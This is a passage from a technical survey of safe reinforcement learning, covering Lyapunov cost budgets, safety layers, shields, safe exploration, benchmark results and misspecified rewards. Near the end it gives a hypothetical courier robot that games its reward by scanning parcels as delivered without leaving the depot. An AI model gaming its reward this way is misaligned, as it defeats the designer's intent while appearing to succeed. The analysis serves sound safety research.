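If we repeat the substitution until the episode ends, the right-hand side becomes the expected total cost plus a final budget of zero, so J_c(π) ≤ L(s_0) ≤ d.

The remaining problem is to find a useful L. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. The baseline's expected future cost would serve as L, but then a new policy could use none of the allowance that the baseline leaves over. They therefore divide the unused allowance by the baseline's average episode length and add the result to the cost of every step when they compute the budgets.

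Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline has an expected cost of 3, and its episodes last 40 steps on average. Spread over those 40 steps, the unused allowance of 2 adds 0.05 per step, so the budget at the start is 3 + 40 × 0.05 = 5. If the agent later reaches a state from which the baseline would incur a further cost of 1 over 20 more steps, the budget there is 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2.

If this state has no immediate cost, the expected budget in the next state can be at most 2. Suppose action A leads to an expected budget of 1.9 and action B to one of 2.5. A policy that takes B with probability p has an expected next budget of 1.9 + 0.6p, so it may choose B at most one time in six. These figures imply that the baseline chooses B one time in twelve, so the extra 0.05 doubles how often the agent may take the risky action.

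L depends only on the current state, so an agent that has already hit four obstacles has the same budget as one in the same state that has hit none. The limit holds on average over episodes, as it does in CPO, so an agent that has already hit many obstacles in an episode can still hit more.

The allowance doesn't have to be the same at every step. Chow and colleagues also consider a linear program that maximizes the total allowance over all states. Its solution gives the entire allowance to the state the baseline visits least. If the baseline reached that state once in 100 episodes, its allowance would be 2/0.01, or 200, and every other state would get nothing. The proof still holds, but most of the agent's decisions gain no extra freedom, so an equal allowance looks more practical.

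The budgets may also exclude the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that they can choose an allowance that keeps an optimal policy available, provided that the baseline is already close enough to that policy. Checking this condition requires estimating how far the baseline is from the optimal policy, which is hard to do before finding that policy.

### Improving a policy within its budgets

When the transition probabilities are known, safe policy iteration improves the policy in rounds. Each round computes the budgets from the current policy, then solves a small linear program for each state to find the mixture of actions with the highest expected return within that state's budget. The result becomes the baseline for the next round. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, so is every later one, and that expected return never falls between rounds. Safe value iteration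 is a variant that updates its estimates of future return once per round instead of fully evaluating the current policy first. It also keeps every policy feasible.

For unknown environments, Chow and colleagues apply the same scheme with neural networks. One network estimates future cost and another estimates the number of steps left. The guarantee holds only as far as these estimates are correct.

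The methods were tested on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. A robotic vehicle has to cross the grid, losing 1 unit of reward per move and gaining 1,000 on arrival. It can drive through obstacles at a cost of 1 each time, and the normal cost limit is 5. Noise sends it to a random neighbouring square in 5% of moves.

With a known model, safe policy iteration stayed within the cost limit and earned good returns at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Safe value iteration did too, but numerical instability reduced its return as the obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method came close to the best return in most settings but broke the limit when there were many obstacles. Chow and colleagues also ran older methods that replace the limit on total cost with stricter conditions that are easier to enforce. These always met the limit but hardly improved on the starting policy.

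In the tests without a model, the agents received either their position or an image of the whole map as input, and the limit was 1 or 5. The Lyapunov agents achieved good returns, sometimes similar to those of agents with no limit. Once they had found a safe policy, all their later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often had lower returns and were more likely to violate the limit, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier. However, Chow and colleagues started every agent from a randomised policy to make the task harder, so the Lyapunov agents lacked the feasible baseline that the proof assumes. The results show that the method can recover from a poor start, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

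### Correcting continuous actions

An algorithm can solve a linear program for every state of a grid, but not for a robot with infinitely many states and actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) presents two methods that can be used for such a robot.

Parameter projection adjusts the parameters of the policy network so that the new policy satisfies the Lyapunov conditions. It cannot impose infinitely many conditions, so it averages them over a sample of states. It therefore no longer checks each state, which was the main reason to use a Lyapunov function. If every step has the same allowance, the averaged condition is equivalent to the constraint in CPO.

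Action projection keeps that check. The network proposes an action, and an extra final layer changes it by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition in the current state. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had introduced this safety layer for the simpler problem of keeping a sensor reading, such as the temperature in a data centre, below a limit at every step.

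Dalal and colleagues predict the next reading as the present reading plus g·a. Here a is the action, and g lists how strongly the reading responds to each part of it. A neural network computes g from the state. If the predicted reading is over the limit, the layer replaces a with a − λg, where

λ = (predicted reading − limit)/(g·g)

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and a cooling system has two controls with sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.8. The policy proposes settings of 2 and 1, which would raise the temperature by 2 degrees, to 26. That is 1 degree over the limit, and g·g is 1, so λ is 1 and the layer changes the settings to 1.4 and 0.2. The predicted temperature is then 25. The formula works when at most one limit is at risk of being exceeded at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle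 is the closest.

To learn the sensitivities, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending an episode early if the agent broke a limit. They then trained agents to move an object around a bounded region in simulation, and report that the agents never violated a constraint during training. This claim doesn't cover the earlier random episodes. In a real plant, logs of past operation could replace those episodes, and they designed the method with such logs in mind.

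The layer checks only one step ahead, so it suits systems whose actions have mostly short-term effects. Because an object with momentum cannot stop at once, Dalal and colleagues set the limit slightly inside the true boundary.

Chow and colleagues project actions using expected future cost instead of the sensor reading. The layer limits how much more future cost an action can add than the baseline's action would in the same state. With discount factor γ, the limit per step is (1 − γ)(d − J_c(π_B)), where d is the total cost limit and J_c(π_B) is the baseline policy's expected discounted cost. If the baseline's cost is 2 below the total limit and γ is 0.99, each action can add at most 0.02.

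On simulated running and gathering tasks, both projections soon brought the cost below the limit, while under the Lagrangian method the cost hovered around it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. Chow and colleagues used parameter projection, without CPO's line search, as a stand-in for CPO, so they did not compare their methods with the original algorithm.

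Their harder test was a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach goals without ramming into obstacles. The cost was the energy of its collisions, which was limited to 100. The Lyapunov agents reached the goal before using up this limit more often than the Lagrangian ones. But all the methods settled at an average cost above the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned estimates, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict. They also put an action-projection policy on a real robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around. It avoided the obstacles, although it wobbled more than in simulation and several times stayed put when it could not find a clear path.

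### Solving a safety game in advance

A car heading towards a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, so looking one step ahead is not enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why its shields plan ahead.

Building a shield requires a written rule and an abstract model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The model is a finite description of how the environment might respond to each action. It can be much coarser than the real environment, but it must allow for everything that can really happen.

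The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

An algorithm turns the rule and the model into a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent, who may pick any response the model allows. The algorithm first marks every situation that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks a situation as lost if, whatever the controller does, the opponent can bring about one that is already lost. It repeats this step until it finds no more. In every remaining situation, the controller has at least one action that is certain to lead to another remaining situation, so it can stay safe indefinitely. The shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest.

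For the tank, the game has 602 states. Solving it gives a shield that forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, opening the valve could fill the tank, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. The shield blocks an action if the model allows any sequence of events, however unlikely, in which that action leads to an unavoidable violation.

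The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still permit opening it at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

### Shields during and after training

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the first safe one.

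When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn. The designer can punish the agent for the action it proposed, or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned, which gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe proposals. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy has stopped making them, so the shield has to remain in place after training.

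A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs will also converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. The agent may need to observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. A post-posed shield must also replace actions according to a fixed rule, so that the same proposal in the same situation always has the same distribution of outcomes.

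Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grids, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and a water tank. The car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield enforced rules about when to surface without affecting the agent's score. In the water tank, shielded agents found policies as good as those of unshielded agents, and found them much sooner. On one of the grids, which had a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe proposals found the best path. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took at most about 2 seconds to compute, but the models were small, and those of the grids described the environment exactly.

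An agent can perform worse if its shield is added only after training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) study systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball. In one task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. They compared a shield active throughout training with one added to an agent trained without it. When the added shield could replace an unsafe action with any of several safe ones, they tried four ways of choosing among them.

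| When the shield was active | How it chose a replacement | Following score (lower is better) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training only | At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training only | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training only | To minimise the score | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training only | By the agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| During and after training | Not applicable | 6,912 | Not applicable |

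The agent that trained with the shield scored 39% lower than one with random replacements, and choosing the replacements more cleverly recovered little of the difference. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, which the shield then interrupts without offering a good alternative. They also gave agents with no shield penalties of up to 1,000 for safety violations. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

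An operator who already has a trained system may still prefer the added shield, because it makes the existing policy safe without retraining, even though the car's following score is worse.

### When every action carries some risk

In a noisy environment, nearly every action may have a tiny chance of ending in failure, and a classical shield could then block nearly everything. Probabilistic shields, or δ-shields, instead compare each action with the safest one available. They allow an action if

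δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest available risk

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. If the safest action has a 1% risk of failure, others may have up to 2%. If the safest has 20%, others may have up to 40%. The agent always has something to do, whereas a fixed ceiling of 10% would leave it with no permitted action in the second case. The rule also has an odd consequence: if one action carries no risk at all, the shield blocks every action that carries any.

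In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute such shields while the agent is running. An offline shield needs the risk of every action in every state in advance, and the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. While an agent travels down a corridor, their algorithm works out the risks at the next junction, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. They compare this with an offline shield for a similar problem, which took about 6 hours to compute for a horizon of 10 steps.

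In the learning experiment, the shield looked 15 steps ahead, and the shielded snake never lost a game through a collision. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for a snake trained without a shield. The shield relied on a model, supplied by the experimenters, of how the opposing snake chooses its corridors.

Keeping each decision's risk low does not necessarily keep the total risk low. A shield that accepted an independent 1% risk at each of 20 decisions would allow an 18% chance of failure overall. Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that δ-shields provide no guarantee about the overall probability of failure. They also prove that no shield can keep this probability below a limit and still allow every policy that meets the limit.

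In one example, the agent ends up in one of two places with equal probability, and each place offers one safe action and one that leads to certain failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the risky action only in the first place is within the limit, and so is a policy that takes it only in the second. To permit both policies, the shield has to allow both risky actions. But then it also allows a policy that takes the risky action in whichever place it reaches, and that policy always fails. This happens because the shield can check only the path the agent actually took, while the total risk also depends on what the agent would have done on the other paths.

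A Lyapunov function avoids this difficulty by dividing up the risk in advance. Suppose failure has a cost of 1, so the limit d is 0.5. Budgets of 1 for the first place and 0 for the second average to 0.5 and permit the risky action only in the first. Budgets of 0.5 for each permit it half the time in both. Both divisions keep the agent within the limit, but each rules out some safe policies.

Heck and colleagues construct shields that make a similar commitment. A saturated shield allows a set of policies, and adding any other policy would break the guarantee. They build towards one step by step from records of past situations and actions, and the shield remains safe throughout. The main weakness is that a permissive shield can require very many records. They also tested two simpler designs. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the paths it does not observe, allowed the same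 actions as a classical shield. An optimistic one, which assumes the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

### Where the model comes from

For anything more complicated than a grid or a tank, building the model can be the hardest part. Brorholt and colleagues divide the range of possible states into small cells and run a simulator from several points in each cell to see where every action can lead. Sampling can miss some of these outcomes. For a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion, a shield built from two sample points per dimension on the coarser of two grids was unsafe. With four points per dimension, they let an agent take random actions under the shield for a million episodes and found no violations. A method that covers every possible starting point proves safety instead of only testing for it, but it took 41 hours on the finer grid, compared with 19 minutes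 for sampling.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the transition probabilities are unknown. The method estimates a range for each probability from sampled experience, then builds a shield that is safe for the worst values in those ranges. The shield guarantees safety with high confidence, and the agent's expected return recovers as the number of samples increases. However, the samples are collected before the shield exists, so collecting them may require a separate safeguard.

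The paper also claims that its shields allow every safe policy and no unsafe one. An MDP with known probabilities is a special case of the problem the paper studies, so this claim and the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues can both be correct only if the two papers define a shield differently.

Software can also do some of the work of building a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a workflow that builds a shield from a model and a safety rule, using a set of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. In one of them, an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents committed only a few violations and earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

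### What each check requires

The methods differ in what people must supply and in what the check limits.

| Method | What people must supply | What the check limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | A cost function, a limit d, a feasible baseline policy, and a model or data for estimating future cost | Expected total cost |
| Learned safety layer | A measurable reading and a limit for each hazard, with records of single steps | The predicted reading after the next step |
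| Classical shield | A written rule and a model that covers everything the environment might do | Any possible violation of the rule |
| Probabilistic shield | A written rule, transition probabilities or samples for estimating them, and an acceptable level of risk | The probability of a violation |

A designer who can describe the environment but has no safe policy to start from could use a classical shield. A designer who has a cautious controller but no model might find a Lyapunov method easier, though its guarantee depends on learned estimates.

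None of these checks uses the reward to decide whether an action is safe. Reward affects the Lyapunov budgets only indirectly, because the best policy found in one round becomes the baseline for the next. Könighofer and colleagues leave reward out of their model of the environment because safety computations do not need it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, the agent's task is to save energy, and the designers do not know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. They can still compute the shield, which would be the same if the task were to use as much energy as possible.

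## How much harm is done while the agent is still learning?

A shield can protect an agent from its first action onward, but only because someone has already modelled what each action might do. An agent without such a model has to find out which actions are harmful, most obviously by trying them.

Suppose the courier robot has never taken the fast route, which carries a one-in-500 chance of a serious accident with cost 100. With a limit of 0.05, the robot may always take the fast route only if that chance is at most one in 2,000. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, it would need about 6,000 fast deliveries without an accident. But the first accident would happen after 500 fast deliveries on average, so the robot would probably have an accident before it had any evidence that the route is too dangerous.

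The robot may still end up with a safe final policy, which is all that safe convergence requires. Safe exploration also requires it to respect the limit throughout training. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that the difficulty of simulating people and complex systems would lead to more training in the real world, where the difference does matter. A language-model agent with access to real computer systems could also do harm during training.

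Many standard algorithms make the problem worse by discarding each batch of experience after using it once. Ray and colleagues point out that such an algorithm has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They suggest storing past experience or learning a model of the environment, so that the agent can learn more from each accident.

Information given in advance can prevent some accidents. People might teach the agent the limits or give it a safe policy to start from. The agent can also use the fact that neighbouring states tend to be similarly dangerous, or keep to actions it can undo.

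### Starting from a safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove that an agent that knows one strictly safe policy can avoid breaking the limit during learning, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is below the limit d. The agent also knows this policy's expected cost, but not the environment's transition probabilities, rewards or costs.

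The further the baseline's cost is below the limit, the more the agent can explore. The courier's baseline is to always go slow, which has a cost of 0, or 0.05 below the limit. In the milder case, where the fast route causes scrapes with cost 1, suppose the robot knows only that a fast delivery has a cost of at most 1. It can safely go fast in 5% of deliveries, because even in the worst case its expected cost would be 0.05. As experience lowers the highest plausible cost, the robot can go fast more often.

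| Highest plausible cost of a fast delivery | Share of deliveries that may be fast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 (the true cost) | 25% |

An agent can therefore cause harm even with zero violation. At the first stage the robot has a scrape in 1% of its deliveries, which is how it learns the fast route's expected cost. The theorem guarantees only that the expected cost of every policy stays within d. If d is zero, no policy can be strictly safe, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the worst plausible outcome is an accident with cost 100, the robot has to start by taking the fast route in one of every 2,000 deliveries and will learn very slowly.

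Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, works as follows:

- Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from the averages so far.
- Raise every cost estimate by a margin that shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action in that state. The margin also covers errors in the transition probabilities.
- Raise every reward estimate by a larger margin, which makes unfamiliar actions attractive.
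- Repeat the baseline until its own raised cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and d.
- From then on, use a linear program to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d.

The raised costs keep the agent safe, and the raised rewards give it a reason to explore. The agent earns less reward because of this caution. Theorists measure the loss as regret, which is how much less total reward the agent earns over K episodes than the best feasible policy would. The regret of OptPess-LP grows roughly with √K, so running four times as many episodes doubles the total regret and halves the average per episode. Regret is also inversely proportional to the gap, so a baseline with half as much room below the limit roughly doubles it.

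Earlier algorithms also had regret that grew with √K, but their total violation of the limit grew at that rate too. C-UCRL, an algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff, had already achieved zero violation, but it assumed the transition probabilities were known, and its regret grew faster than √K.

| Algorithm | What the agent knows in advance | Growth of regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier optimistic algorithms | No safe policy | √K | Grows with √K |
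| C-UCRL | The transition probabilities | T^(3/4) over T steps | Zero |
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy | √K | Zero |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | That a strictly safe policy exists, and its cost | √K | At most a constant |

The last algorithm in the table, also by Liu and colleagues, is for an agent that has no safe policy to start from. It is a Lagrangian method that adds a margin to the cost and reduces it as learning proceeds. The agent breaks the limit in early episodes, but its total violation never exceeds a fixed constant, however long it trains. Episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it in this total, so an agent could do a lot of harm at first and offset it in the total by being cautious later.

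The constants are also enormous. In a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a gap of 1 and a confidence of 95%, the paper's formulas imply that OptPess-LP would repeat the baseline for more than 100 million episodes before trying anything else. The extra margin in OptPess-PrimalDual would take about 80 billion episodes to fall to half the gap. The results establish what an agent needs to know to explore safely, but the margins are far too cautious to use on a real robot as they stand.

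### Expanding a safe region

A rover on unknown ground may have no safe policy except to stay where it is. But ground next to a gentle slope is usually fairly gentle too. If the rover measures a slope of 20 degrees, its limit is 25 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, then everything within 2.5 metres is safe. The rover can drive there, measure again and extend the safe region.

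*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) develops this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses nearby measurements to predict the value at an untried point, with a margin of error. SafeMDP starts from a set of states and actions known to be safe, and tries a new one only when the model indicates that it meets the safety limit. The method applies to environments with finitely many states and no randomness in their transitions, and the paper tests it on a rover exploring an unknown map.

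This kind of exploration depends on a measurement that gives some warning before the limit. Slope gives that warning, but a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact, as in Safety Gym, does not. The rover also can't reach safe ground beyond a belt of unsafe ground, however valuable the safe ground might be. And a place can be safe but impossible to leave, so SafeMDP also makes sure the rover can get back.

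### Keeping a way back

The requirement that the agent be able to return comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. Physical systems are rarely ergodic. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again.

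Moldovan and Abbeel instead look for policies that preserve the ability to return. If someone recalls the agent at a random moment, it must be able to get back to its home state with at least a chosen probability, the safety level. This probability reflects both chance and the agent's ignorance of the environment. Suppose a rover is in a valley with one exit, which is equally likely to be in the north or the south, and it cannot recover from choosing wrongly. A way out certainly exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of picking it. The definition therefore requires a single return plan whose probability of success meets the safety level.

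Even deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the probability of return, which makes the rover more cautious than necessary. Their algorithm first finds the best return plan from every state, then solves a CMDP that maximises an exploration bonus while keeping the bound above the safety level. The constraint comes from the agent's beliefs about the terrain, so nobody has to write a cost function, but somebody does have to supply the initial beliefs.

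In Moldovan and Abbeel's main experiment, the terrain data came from satellite measurements of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
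|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Requiring a 98% chance of return more than doubled what the rover learned, because without the requirement it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that was meant to meet the 98% level but used only the average transition probabilities, ignoring their uncertainty, did as badly as one with no requirement. Safe explorers also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grid worlds. The rover learned most at a lower requirement, 70%, but an operator with only one rover might not want to take that much risk.

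Ray and colleagues regard reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots but a flawed general definition of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A courier robot that followed it strictly could never hand over a parcel it couldn't get back. Reversibility can also permit harm. If the state includes only the robot's position, the robot can scrape a parked car and still return to its starting state.

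### What training cost in Safety Gym

To compare algorithms, researchers need to measure the harm done during learning. When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, papers either compared graphs of cost by eye or counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Safety Gym has 18 environments with hazards, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two hazard densities. Another nine have no hazards, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task at all.

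Ray and colleagues measure the average return per episode, the average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. They treat the cost rate as a measure of regret for safety, and they count all costs, including those within the limit, because equal totals usually mean equal amounts of risk.

Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the average training episode stays within the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025. Even at a cost rate of 0.025, a simple robot that trains for 10 million steps takes 250,000 unsafe steps, and the four-legged robot, Doggo, which trains for 100 million steps, takes 2.5 million.

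They acknowledge that the cost rate can hide when harm occurs during training. Serious harm near the start may barely raise the rate over a long run, and a run whose cost swings widely, as the courier's did with a Lagrangian multiplier, can have the same rate as a steady one.

The next table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments and three random seeds. Each figure is relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 on every measure.

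| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the final excess over the limit and reduced the cost rate by about three-quarters. CPO reduced the final excess by only 41% and the cost rate by 35%. This contradicted the original 2017 CPO paper, in which CPO controlled costs better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned predictor of failures that gave CPO a safety margin in the 2017 paper. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that the results may not show each one's best performance.

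The Lagrangian methods kept costs low but lost much of their return. On Doggo, PPO with a multiplier had a relative return of 0.00, and TRPO with a multiplier had 0.05. Unconstrained PPO had learned to walk, but the constrained agents struggled to learn to walk safely. A robot that makes no progress can have a low cost rate, so the cost rate means little without the return.

### Evidence from newer benchmarks

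In the GUARD benchmark, Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and ran eight algorithms on 72 combinations of robot, task and hazard. They report that CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching zero violations. Theory gives some reason to expect this, since a limit of zero leaves no room to explore.

Zhao and colleagues also compared families of algorithms by cost rate on four of the combinations. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall and gave up reward when necessary. CPO and PCPO kept more of the reward but were less safe, especially with complex robots, which agrees with the Safety Gym results. Safety layers, which correct each action, worked only for simple robots. But elsewhere the paper reports that safety layers reduced costs more than the other methods did, so their ranking is unclear. The agents with safety layers also learned without any constraint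 for the first third of training, to collect data for the layer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, aim for a safe final policy and set aside safe exploration, so they do not try to prevent every violation during training. They think preventing every violation belongs more to control engineering and needs a known model of the dynamics or a carefully designed energy function. They also argue that a near-zero limit on a whole episode's cost is hard to learn from, because an episode may contain thousands of steps, any of which can break the limit, and the total doesn't identify which action was at fault. Their method therefore limits expected future cost at every step. They still plot the cost rate throughout training for all six tasks, so readers can see how much harm each method did before it became safe.

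Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the cost rate ignores how costs are spread over time. They compare two paths of similar total cost past a forbidden zone. One stays inside the zone for eight steps in a row, while the other crosses the zone's edge several times but never stays inside for more than three steps in a row. They consider the second path less harmful, and also more informative, because it shows the agent where the boundary is.

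Eckel and colleagues' alternative measure divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. It keeps the largest value from each batch of episodes and averages these values over a period of training. For 50-step episodes, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. They calculate the measure separately for each third of training because they expect most exploration at the beginning. The measure suits harms that build up, such as overheating, but not sudden ones, because a fatal collision that lasts one step would score lower than a slow drift across a line.

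They also built a small test environment, Circle2D, in which the agent has to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden zone without entering the zone. The best permitted position lies in a corridor cut into the zone. In the easiest version where the agent could physically enter the zone, only one of five algorithms settled in that corridor while respecting the cost limit. That algorithm reused stored experience and had a smoothed logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. In the two harder versions, which had more cut-outs to distract the agent, none of the five did.

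More recent papers don't always report the harm done during training in a form that others can compare. In their 2025 paper on C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues claim "strict feasibility during training", but they write in their discussion of the results that policies stayed within the limit for most training iterations. They show training curves, some of which they describe as hand-picked, and their results table gives only final returns and costs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does report violations during training, though its shielded agents relied on a model of the environment from their first step.

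## Why does the framework need a reward from outside?

None of the agents described so far had to work out its own task. The courier robot started with a reward of 10 for a fast delivery and 6 for a slow one, and the simulator gave the Safety Gym robots a reward after every step.

Constrained methods assume a reward in three senses, which have different consequences. The definition of a constrained Markov decision process includes a reward, experiments supply one ready-made, and the guarantees concern only the one supplied.

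### In the definition, the experiments and the proofs

The cost limits only determine which policies are feasible, so without a reward, all feasible policies are equally good. The courier may go fast in a quarter of its deliveries, always go slow, or stay in the depot all day, and an algorithm with no reward could correctly return any of these policies.

Stating the task as another limit would require the same outside information as a reward. For example, a designer could require the robot to deliver at least 95% of its parcels, which would make staying in the depot infeasible, but somebody would still have to supply the function that counts deliveries.

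The definition does not specify where the reward comes from. In most experiments it comes with the simulator, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They divide an applied project into four steps: describe the desired behaviour, write a reward function whose best policy behaves that way, train an agent, and check what it does. Most published research improves the training step. In their work on C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues likewise list an "extrinsic reward function" among the given parts of the problem. Taking the reward as given makes sense because researchers can compare two algorithms fairly only if both optimise the same reward.

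CPO's worst-case bound, the Lyapunov budgets and the regret of OptPess-LP all concern J_r, J_c or both, which depend on the functions r and c that the designer supplied. If the designer replaces r with another function, the theorems still hold for the new function, so they can't establish that r matches what the designer wanted.

### A courier with the wrong reward

Suppose that fast deliveries often break the parcels, so that a fast delivery is truly worth 5, but the reward function still assigns it 10. The algorithm finds that the best feasible policy goes fast a quarter of the time, with an expected cost of 0.05, exactly at the limit. It computes an expected reward of 7, but the true value is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.75, which is less than the 6 from always going slow.

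| Cost limit d | Share of fast deliveries | Expected reward by the algorithm's count | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 7 | 5.75 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 8 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 or more | 100% | 10 | 5 |

The guarantee on cost holds even with the wrong reward, because the robot stays within every limit in the table. The limit also reduces the damage, since the route with the inflated reward happens to be the risky one. But the multiplier becomes misleading. At a limit of 0.05 it is 20, so an operator would expect to gain 0.2 in reward by raising the limit by 0.01, but would actually lose 0.05.

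A cost limit gives no protection against a mistaken reward if the behavior it rewards has no cost. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for each parcel it scans as delivered, and it can scan parcels without leaving the depot. Scanning them there has a cost of 0, so the robot scans every parcel in the depot and delivers none. The cost limit never binds, and the theorems about the algorithm still hold.

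A reward function is misspecified when it looks right but maximising it leads to behaviour the designer did not want. Often the designer has left something out. For instance, a reward for reaching a destination omits the safety margins that a good driver keeps. Once somebody notices such an omission, a separate cost can fill the gap. But a cost cannot correct a reward that describes the task itself wrongly, unless the designer foresees the particular wrong behaviour and forbids it.

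A mistaken cost function is more dangerous than a mistaken reward, because it undermines the safety guarantee. If the fast route's true expected cost were 0.4 but the designer had entered 0.2, the robot would incur twice the permitted cost while appearing to meet its limit.

### Putting a learned reward into the same mathematics

A person does not have to write r by hand. The linear program needs a number for each state and action, and CPO needs one for each recorded step. A function learned from people's judgements can provide these numbers as well as a simulator can, for both reward and cost.

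The guarantees then have to allow for errors in the learned functions. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, these errors can add up over the episode to an error of at most ε/(1 − γ) in a policy's expected discounted return. The algorithm might overestimate the return of the policy it chooses by that much and underestimate the return of the best policy by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2.

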